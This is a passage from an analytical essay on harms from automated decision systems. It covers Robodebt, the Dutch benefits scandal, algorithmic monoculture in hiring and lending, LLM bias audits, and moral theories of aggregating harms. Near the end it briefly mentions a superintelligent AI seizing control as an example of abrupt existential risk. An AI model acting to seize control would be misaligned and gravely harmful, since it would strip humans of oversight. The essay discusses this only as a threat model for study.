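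The full extent of the harm is still unsettled. More than 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages by June 2026, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss its target of completing financial compensation by the end of 2027. Some children of affected parents had gone into care. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), raised the ruling with the government a week later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

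The official count may also be too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Palmen rejected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the postal records behind the claim show only that the tax administration sent a standard letter and do not show how the parent replied. She also refused to reassess the cases, so the dispute is unlikely to end soon. If NRC is right, at most about 23,750 recognised victims remain, which is still a large number of families to push into debt.

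### How severe the harm was

Both cases are severe under the Berkeley definition, which counts economic loss. They would not be catastrophic risks under California's SB 53, because the harm came from many separate decisions and did not involve any of the causes the law lists.

OpenAI's definition, which sets a financial threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, is harder to apply. The Dutch government has budgeted about €11.3 billion for its recovery operation, well under a tenth of $200 billion. But the Netherlands has about 18 million inhabitants, so the cost is roughly €630 per person, while a $200 billion loss in the United States would be about $590 per person. Relative to population, the Dutch cost is on the scale of a disaster that OpenAI would call severe.

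The cost of compensation is only a rough measure of harm. The Dutch figure includes administration and perhaps payments to people who were not victims, and it leaves out losses that money can't repair. Still, the Dutch case would fall short of severe only under an absolute threshold so high that a small country could hardly ever reach it.

### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues offered a general explanation for cases like Robodebt in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that debates about AI ethics and policy usually take for granted that a system works, and then ask whether people will use it well. Many deployed systems simply fail at their task. From a public database of AI incidents, they selected 283 cases in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and used them to sort failures into four groups:

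- The task is impossible, such as judging a person's criminality from their face.
- The developers made a mistake in designing or building the system.
- The system fails after release, when it meets conditions its developers did not expect.
- The seller exaggerates or invents what the system can do.

Robodebt belongs partly in the first group and partly in the second. Nobody can work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total alone, so the designers relied on an assumption that was false for many of the people affected.

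Raji and colleagues' argument exposes a limitation of frontier safety frameworks, though it wasn't about those frameworks and predates most of them. Capability tests are meant to find a system's best performance, so a model that gives correct instructions for a weapon in one attempt out of 20 is alarming. For a benefits system, rare failures matter more than best performance. If Robodebt had been wrong about only one person in 20, it would still have raised about 21,650 false debts among 433,000 people. A capability test would have shown that it could match records and divide by 26, which would not have worried anyone.

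The department could have tested the system cheaply by taking a few hundred old cases with complete payslips, calculating each debt from the real fortnightly earnings and again from the average, and comparing the results. Such a test checks whether a system does what its owner claims, and somebody has to run it for the particular use of the system.

The argument fits the Dutch case less well. The data protection authority objected to the use of nationality because it was discriminatory, and that objection would stand even if nationality had made the scores more accurate. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a better model might have done more damage, because it would have found more families with small mistakes in their paperwork. Raji and colleagues give a good reason to add tests of function, but such tests wouldn't catch every simple system that does severe harm. They also can't replace capability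 tests where a model is dangerous because it works, as with biological weapons.

### Officials, laws and software

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still deny that software caused the harm. Australian government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal then struck down averaging in numerous individual cases, and the scheme carried on. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*). She also blamed politicians' attitudes, observing in a passage reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that the evidence showed very little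 welfare fraud, although ministers had long given the opposite impression.

The sceptic's case is even stronger in the Netherlands. The compensation scheme covers cases as far back as 2005, eight years before the risk model. A separate anti-fraud unit investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën uses five criteria to decide whether officials were biased against a parent, including whether they stopped the allowance without an individual assessment, cut it over the slightest irregularity, or demanded too many documents. All five concern the conduct of officials. Popular accounts that attribute all 43,753 recognised cases to an algorithm are therefore wrong.

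But a tool can still contribute to harm when a person is responsible for using it. A biological attack also needs a person who decides to carry it out, and developers still worry about the model that helps. For weapons, they measure the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could do without it. The same idea is useful for simple systems.

In Australia, staff had previously handled about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. By late 2016, the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly 50 times the earlier rate. Officials had sometimes applied the same unlawful formula by hand, but they could not have reached so many people so fast that way.

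In the Netherlands the model probably changed who was harmed more than how many were, since the number of checks also depended on how many officials were available to do them. That change was itself a serious harm. By the end of 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints about the benefits agency, and Palmen reports that it found indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one. The complainants chose to come forward, so the proportion isn't representative of all the parents, and the rulings covered the agency's overall treatment of them.

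The sceptic's argument about the remedy is much stronger. Robodebt had no trained model, and the Dutch model was far less capable than the frontier models of its day. The Seoul promises and the Berkeley thresholds apply only to frontier models, so neither would have covered these systems. In both countries, the government agency that ran the system also harmed people with it, so there was no outside AI company whose framework could have stopped it.

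The two cases show that severe harm does not require advanced capability, but they give almost no support to the claim that frontier developers' thresholds are a suitable way to prevent it. Agencies, legislators and courts controlled the checks that might have worked, such as the payslip comparison or a proportionate repayment rule, so these checks fall under deployers' duties and public law.

A benefits agency could build a similar system on a frontier model today. The model's developer could help, for example by testing whether scores change with an applicant's nationality or by forbidding customers to raise debts without human review, but it could not change the rule that turned a €200 gap in the paperwork into a €10,000 debt. The agency might well get a warning from a capable model that averaging was unlawful, but the Australian government went ahead despite the same warning from its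 own lawyers.

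## How harm accumulates in hiring and lending

The Australian and Dutch systems each belonged to one government, which could therefore eventually count the debts and repay them. In hiring and lending, thousands of separate firms make the decisions, and a firm seldom knows how an applicant fared elsewhere. The Berkeley argument's second premise is that harm accumulates as AI spreads through domains like these.

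A tool with a fixed error rate obviously does more harm as more employers use it. The accumulation is more interesting if the harm falls repeatedly on the same people, or if nobody can see it by examining one firm at a time. That could happen because employers make the same error, because small disadvantages multiply over several stages, or because one refusal makes the next more likely.

### Shared errors

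Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.3. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they all use the same system in the same way, all ten reject the same 300,000 in every million qualified applicants. Each employer rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants in both cases, so an auditor who examines only one employer can't tell the two cases apart.

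The total number of wrongful rejections doesn't change either, averaging three per applicant. When employers judge independently, most applicants suffer a few, and only about 3 per cent suffer none. When employers share a system, 70 per cent suffer none and 30 per cent suffer ten. The harm therefore builds up in the same people, which makes the earlier comparison with lead in food more apt.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this situation algorithmic monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms take turns hiring the top remaining candidate on either their own ranking or a more accurate one from a single vendor. They mainly asked whether firms lose out when everyone buys the same ranking. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman focused on the applicants. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they argued that excluding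 the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Creel and others studied how monoculture leads to uniform outcomes, with CV screening as their main example. In 2023, Toups and colleagues found such outcomes in deployed machine-learning systems.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence from real hiring. It analyses 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to identify people who played like the client's current employees. These were not language models. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications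 received a negative recommendation, and employers usually rejected those applicants without a person considering them.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have got none (0.418^4). Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.1 per cent by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation.

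For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used a field experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants ignored by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is not decisive, because the economists made their invented applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ten careful employers judging separately might all turn down someone unsuited to the work. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability and acknowledge that this affects their finding. Rejections of real applicants clearly fell on the same people more often than chance would predict, but it is unknown how many of those rejections were mistakes.

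They also tested how complete the exclusion was by running 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants applied only to jobs related to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to be 99.9 per cent sure of getting a recommendation. If the models' recommendations had been independent, 10 would have been enough. So nobody in the sample was shut out of the whole market, but unlucky applicants had to search for much longer.

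Employers who buy from different vendors may not avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

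Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of candidates. If 20 firms chose candidates at random, only 0.3 per cent of candidates would get no interview (0.75^20). When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. Using a mix of models therefore left far fewer candidates without an interview than a single model would, but still many more than random selection would. Some of the 20 per cent may have been poorly suited to the job, since all the firms were filling the same one.

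### Whether monoculture leaves more people out of work

The main reply to these worries is that employers still have to fill their vacancies. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) imagine firms that share a ranking of candidates and hire in turn. The first firm takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, so someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not the firms share a system. Hedden and Raghavan credit this point to Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg.

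Their smallest example has two firms and three candidates, with every ranking equally likely. A given candidate has a one in three chance of going without a job, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. Under a shared ranking, the candidate comes last and gets no job in two of the six possible orders. Under separate rankings, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations.

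The ten-employer example has a different result because it fixes each employer's rejection rate and lets the number of jobs vary. Hedden and Raghavan are right that this is an odd assumption about a labour market. The 300,000 people whom all ten employers reject are therefore not 300,000 extra unemployed, because the employers will mostly hire other people instead.

But a one-in-three chance of missing out in a single round can have very different consequences over several rounds. Suppose the same three candidates compete every year for five years, each time for one job at each of two new firms, so that one candidate misses out each year. If all the firms rank them independently, a given candidate's chance of missing out all five times is (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. If all the firms use the same unchanging system, that chance is 1 in 3, because the same person misses out every year.

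The reply also fits lending less well, because a bank that approves one borrower need not refuse another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, separate systems would leave fewer people with no job offer. They object only that separate systems would then be creating more jobs. A roughly fixed threshold is fairly realistic for loans, although lenders have limited funds.

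Monoculture may even have advantages for applicants. In another of the simulations by Kim and colleagues, candidates who got offers under a shared model tended to get several, so they ended up at firms they preferred. Sending more applications also made less difference. Someone who sent 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. The smaller gap helps people who lack the time to apply everywhere. A single system is also easier to inspect and correct than dozens, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, provided somebody has access to it.

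### Small gaps at several stages

Harm can also accumulate inside one application. An employer might use software to target an advert, screen CVs, score a test, assess a video interview and rank the finalists. If each of these five stages passes one group at 0.95 times the rate of another, the first group's overall pass rate is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, times the other's.

American regulators assess such differences with a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, they call it adverse impact and may investigate. The whole process fails the guideline even though each of its five stages easily meets it.

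Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and each of five stages passes 60 per cent of group A and 57 per cent of group B. About 78 people from A and 60 from B get through all five. An auditor who compares applicants with final hires will find that B's success rate is 0.77 times A's, but a vendor that checks only its own stage will find a ratio of 0.95. Even the auditor might take no action, because the usual test gives these numbers a score of about 1.6, below the 1.96 needed for significance. The same rates would be significant with 2,000 applicants from each group, so a small employer can have a large gap for years without producing enough data to confirm it.

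The multiplication assumes that each stage is equally hard on the people who remain. If an early stage unfairly removes members of group B who are only slightly above the standard, those who pass it will be stronger on average than those who pass from group A, and a fair later stage should pass a larger share of them. The gap would then shrink. Finding out whether real gaps multiply or shrink requires following the same applicants from the first stage to the last.

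The guideline can prompt an investigation but doesn't establish that an employer broke the law. Its result also depends on which decisions the auditor groups together. Across all of pymetrics' clients, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position separately, as the guideline intends, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions. These popular positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black candidates. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. A different 5.3 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants, and equal rates there would have moved another 29,320 of their applications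 forward.

These figures come from real decisions, so they are more valuable than laboratory tests. They are probably too low, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race. They do not prove error or illegality, since an employer can sometimes justify a test that has an adverse impact. Pymetrics had tried to remove such differences from every model before using it.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. According to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), American lenders in 2023 refused 16.6 per cent of Black applicants and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic white applicants for an ordinary home-purchase loan. The ratio of approval rates is 83.4 ÷ 94.2 = 0.89, comfortably above four-fifths, although lenders refused Black applicants at almost three times the rate. The four-fifths guideline is for employment, but a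 lender with these approval rates would also pass the similar test that the Berkeley authors proposed.

### Refusals that lead to further refusals

A refusal can also damage the record used for the next decision. Someone refused a job has a longer gap in their CV when they next apply. Someone refused an affordable loan may take an expensive one, miss a payment and have a worse credit history a year later.

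In the simplest case, an applicant faces a 0.3 chance of refusal each time, whatever happened before. The chance of five refusals in a row is then 0.3^5, or about 2,400 in a million. If each refusal instead adds 0.1 to the chance of the next, the chance of five in a row is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.025, or about 25,000 in a million, about ten times as many people.

Feedback also enlarges a small initial bias. If one group's chance of refusal starts at 0.33 instead of 0.3, the number of people refused five times rises by about 1,500 per million without feedback and by about 9,400 with it. An auditor who looked only at the fifth decision might correctly conclude that the system treated people with poor records consistently, but would miss the unfairness in how they got those records.

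Labour economists have good evidence that a longer spell of unemployment makes an interview less likely, and Bommasani and colleagues cite this work as a reason to worry about applicants whom every system rejects. But the effect doesn't depend on AI, because human employers also distrust gaps in a CV. The evidence that hiring software lengthens those gaps is thin, since the pymetrics data don't show how long the rejected applicants stayed out of work. Software that rejects the same people everywhere would plausibly keep them out of work longer, but how much longer is a guess.

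### What audits of CV screening find

All three mechanisms depend on errors or biased decisions, and researchers have tested whether language models produce them, usually by submitting two applications that differ in one respect. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that models used to rank CVs mostly favoured names associated with white people, but that result is no longer typical of the field.

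In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job adverts and asked each model whether to call the candidate for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

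Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap on either measure.

The human benchmark is the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which employers favoured white names by about 1.6 points. On this evidence, a large employer that replaced its recruiters with a recent model might well treat Black applicants better than before. But Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, and a gap favouring Black applicants can accumulate in the same ways as one favouring white applicants.

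An average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a net gap of 3.0 points but changed its answer in about 15 per cent of pairs in which only the name differed. Most of those changes cancelled out between the groups, but they would not cancel out for someone who applied under the same name to ten employers using the same model.

Other audits suggest that bias depends heavily on how the employer uses the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job adverts for six models with public weights. Adverts that stressed assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts with coded hints of exclusion greatly lowered those of non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's sex or race, which an employer could remove from most applications. *The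 Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that "instrument effects", the influence of the test's design, were similar in size to demographic bias in such audits.

The order in which a model reads two CVs may matter more than either candidate's sex. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8 per cent of the time when comparing a man with a woman, but chose whichever candidate was in its favoured position 92.8 per cent of the time. This is harmless on average if employers shuffle the applications, but if they all list applicants alphabetically, the same people lose repeatedly because of their surnames. Tests for discrimination by race or sex might not reveal this.

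In a newer kind of bias, language models that assess CVs can favour text they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common, and had several language models rewrite the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for quality, the larger models scored between 67 and 82 in favour of their own writing, on a scale where zero means no preference. The three models checked against human judges picked their own summary even when the judges thought the human one was better.

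Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. The effect was greatest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If every applicant used AI, it would shrink but not disappear, because some models also preferred their own writing to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's.

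This bias could well be a shared error, since every employer using such a model would put people who write their own CVs at a disadvantage. It is also fairly easy to reduce. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the CV cut its bias score from 82 to 61, and letting two smaller models outvote it cut the score to 30. The models in this study are now old and the shortlists were simulated, so the results show how applicants could lose jobs but don't establish that anyone has.

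### What audits of mortgage decisions find

Researchers have studied language models in lending less than in hiring. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 experimental mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race, and found racial disparities in its decisions. Lenders don't normally put an applicant's race into an underwriting file, so Agarwal and colleagues tested a more realistic way for race to influence decisions, through the applicant's neighbourhood.

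Researchers took applications that American lenders had refused in 2023 and presented each one twice, making 8,373 pairs. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many or most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other moved the applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own income, debts and loan were identical in both versions.

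Three of the four models refused the first version of the applications significantly more often in most comparisons. The gap averaged 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a Llama model adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. It was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications before the move and 34.0 per cent of the same applications after it. The approval rate before the move was therefore 0.69 times the rate after it.

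Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved its average gap, to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen to make unbiased decisions that complied with the law also widened its gap.

The reasons for refusal may matter as much as the refusals, because applicants use them to work out what to fix before reapplying. Mistral refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3 per cent of refusals, compared with 7.7 per cent after the move. Applicants who are given "Other" don't learn what to fix, so they would be more likely to be refused again. A lender that audited only its approval rates would miss this and consider Mistral fair.

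The study is weak evidence about actual borrowers. All four models are small, and a lender would be more likely to use a larger one. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could omit. No person reviewed the decisions. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They also acknowledge that they formatted the prompts in a way the models weren't trained on, which may have changed the effect of the fairness instructions in particular.

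Human lenders also refuse Black and white applicants at different rates, and the 2023 gap shrinks but doesn't disappear when researchers account for credit score, income and debt. A model could therefore add to an existing disparity, reproduce it or reduce it. In this test, the models' reasons for refusal matched the lenders' poorly, so the models were not simply copying lenders' existing practice.

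### When a person makes the final decision

Human review may not stop errors from accumulating. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people who chose candidates on the advice of simulated AI systems, some of them deliberately biased. HR Dive reports that people who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. People with a moderately biased AI tended to choose candidates from whichever group it favoured. With a severely biased one, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

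If reviewers in real firms behave the same way, human review does little to make employers' decisions independent, because recruiters who follow the same system's recommendations will make much the same choices. But the participants had no stake in the result, and a manager who has to work with the new employee may review applicants more carefully.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer between men and women than the platform's AI did alone. More deliberation led to fairer lists. But in an earlier field study, described in *Computer says 'no'* (2023), Pisanelli (2022) found that a simple language model shrank the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human screening.

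AI can also reduce the number of errors. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI-led interviews passed the last interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. If this means employers overlook fewer good applicants, there will be fewer wrongful rejections, even if those that remain fall more heavily on the same people. An assessment of total harm has to include both effects.

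### How widely employers and lenders use these tools

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. In Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026*, a survey of 1,500 American hiring staff, 87 per cent said they used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58 per cent said they used it to screen CVs. Estimates are much lower in official surveys of whole businesses. Only 17 to 20 per cent of American firms used AI for any purpose between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The share across OECD member countries was 20.2 per cent in 2025 (OECD, 2026).

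Big firms do most of the hiring and adopt AI sooner, which explains part of the difference. In the American survey 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, and in the OECD's figures 52 per cent of large firms did. Resume Genius also has an interest in the subject, because it sells CV-writing tools. A survey by the professional body SHRM, summarised by Stealth Agents, falls in between. In 2025, 43 per cent of organisations used AI in human resources, and 44 per cent of those that used it for recruiting screened CVs with it, so at most about 19 per cent of all organisations used AI to screen CVs.

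Surveys disagree just as much about whether AI rejects people on its own. HRD cites a finding that 80 per cent of organisations with such tools never reject anyone without human review. In CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6 per cent of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a person sees them. The 65 per cent figure comes from an online panel of 1,000 human-resources employees, according to MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*. Respondents may also disagree about whether a simple filter, such as a required licence, counts as AI.

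Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry figure that 38 per cent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63 per cent relied on outside vendors for tasks that included sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. An AI that sorts payslips is much less likely to exclude anybody than one that recommends refusing a loan, but the figures don't separate the two.

None of these surveys measures how many employers or lenders depend on the same system, which is what matters most for shared errors. There are signs that the market is concentrated. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used the hiring vendor HireVue, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies. They also found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company. Each of those companies could have examined its own results without learning that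 another company was rejecting the same people, because only pymetrics had the data to show it.

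## Whether many smaller harms can add up to an intolerable one

Suppose a lending system wrongly refuses 100,000 people a year, and each refusal costs the applicant $2,000 on average, mostly because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The losses total $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. No single incident causes the whole loss, so laws such as California's SB 53 would not count it as a catastrophe. The Berkeley argument's third premise is that accumulated harm like this can become intolerable. Records of loans and jobs can show the size of such a harm, but they don't determine whether losses to different people should be added together.

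### A billion dollars at once or over five years

The refusals cost as much as a cyberattack that opens a dam, causing a flood that destroys 5,000 uninsured homes worth $200,000 each but kills nobody. Spreading the lending losses over five years makes little difference by itself. An economist who discounts future losses by 3 per cent a year would value them at about $916 million at the outset, compared with $1 billion for the flood. The flood's suddenness matters more, because 5,000 families need shelter on the same night.

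The size of each loss relative to the victim's wealth may matter most. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so a rich person and a poor person are equally harmed by losing half their wealth. The table applies this assumption to the two cases.

| Event | Victims | Loss each | Share of wealth lost | Total loss of wellbeing (flood = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, households with $250,000 | 5,000 | $200,000 | 80% | 1 |
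| Refusals, applicants with $250,000 | 500,000 | $2,000 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Refusals, applicants with $10,000 | 500,000 | $2,000 | 20% | 14 |

So the refusals could be half as bad as the flood or 14 times as bad, even though both cost the same in dollars. The average may also hide a few terrible losses. If 99,000 of each year's victims lose $500 each and the other 1,000 lose their homes at a cost of $150,500 each, the average is still $2,000.

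The harm is even worse if it falls on one group. In a country with 250 million adults, the five years of refusals would affect one adult in 500. If all the victims belonged to a minority with 2 million adults, they would make up a quarter of that minority, and the relatives who might have lent them money would often be victims too. The refusals would also be discrimination, which many people consider wrong however much harm it does.

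At the other extreme, the system might overcharge 100 million borrowers by $2 a year each. The total loss is still $200 million a year, but hardly any borrower would notice the overcharge. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a total like this has any moral weight.

### The ethics of adding up harms

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up small harms in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it however many people are watching. On his theory, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the viewers cannot combine their objections, and no single viewer's objection is nearly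 as strong as Jones's.

Alastair Norcross defends the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that enough mild headaches would be worse than a death. Part of his argument is a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a great many people each suffering a slightly less serious harm, and that seems less bad than even more people each suffering a slightly milder one. After enough steps, the harm is a mild headache. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, must accept that enough headaches would be worse than a death.

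Norcross also points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think a government may keep a higher one for drivers' convenience. A follower of Scanlon can reply that each driver gains from the higher limit in exchange for a very small risk, so nobody is simply sacrificed to the others. The chain of comparisons is harder to answer, but it may require an absurdly large number of victims. If each step reduces the harm by a tenth and doubles the number of victims, 50 steps reduce the harm to about half a per cent of the original and require about 10^15 people, thousands of times as many as have ever lived. Norcross could therefore be right in principle even if no real policy would cause enough headaches to outweigh a death.

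Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He would add up lesser harms only if each is serious enough compared with the greatest harm on the other side. A lesser harm qualifies if a person could permissibly spare themselves that harm instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. People may save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. Headaches don't count against a death, however many there are, because people may not let a stranger die to avoid one.

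Refusing to add up small harms, as these theories do, doesn't always favour the company, because its best defence may be a sum of small benefits. Suppose the lending system also makes loans cheaper to process, saving 10 million customers $30 a year each, or $300 million in total. Someone who simply adds up the money would keep the system, because this gain exceeds the $200 million loss. Under Scanlon's approach, the lender should withdraw it, because a $2,000 loss is a stronger objection than a $30 one. Voorhoeve's test gives a less clear answer, since many people think they may keep $30 even if giving it up would save a stranger $2,000. But if some applicants lose their homes, a $30 saving is surely irrelevant to a harm that serious.

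The theories also affect priorities. Suppose a regulator only has enough staff to prevent either the refusals or a cyberattack that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 50 people. Once the victims are known, a person who dies has a far stronger complaint than a person who loses $2,000. Before the victims are known, each of the 250 million adults faces a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of 80 cents, and a 1 in 5 billion chance of death. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding that risk of death worth a fifth of a cent. On this comparison, everyone has more reason to want the lending system fixed. Johann Frick defends comparing people's prospects beforehand in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), but other philosophers who reject aggregation disagree.

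The comparison reverses for a weapon that could kill 5 million people. At the same probability, the risk to each adult is 1 in 50,000, and avoiding it is worth $200 per adult. This is a good reason to prioritize the worst weapons, even if the refusals aren't trivial.

Adding up harms within one person's life is much less controversial. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse the same applicant, that applicant can complain about the whole $20,000. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps with cases where each contribution is too small to notice. He imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases every victim's pain, so that together they inflict agony. Parfit argues that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they all do together.

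The third premise is therefore fairly secure when losses are serious for individuals or fall repeatedly on the same people, but much less secure for a $2 overcharge. A regulator who wanted a threshold that most of these philosophers could accept would count the people who lose more than a certain amount over several years, rather than relying on the total cost alone.

### Accumulative existential risk

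Small harms can also matter because they can lead to a catastrophe, in which case nobody needs to decide how many refused loans are as bad as a death. Kasirzadeh (2024) develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The definition she quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord fits this view because it excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust between people. A modest shock then causes one system to fail, the failure spreads to others that depend on it, and society collapses irreversibly.

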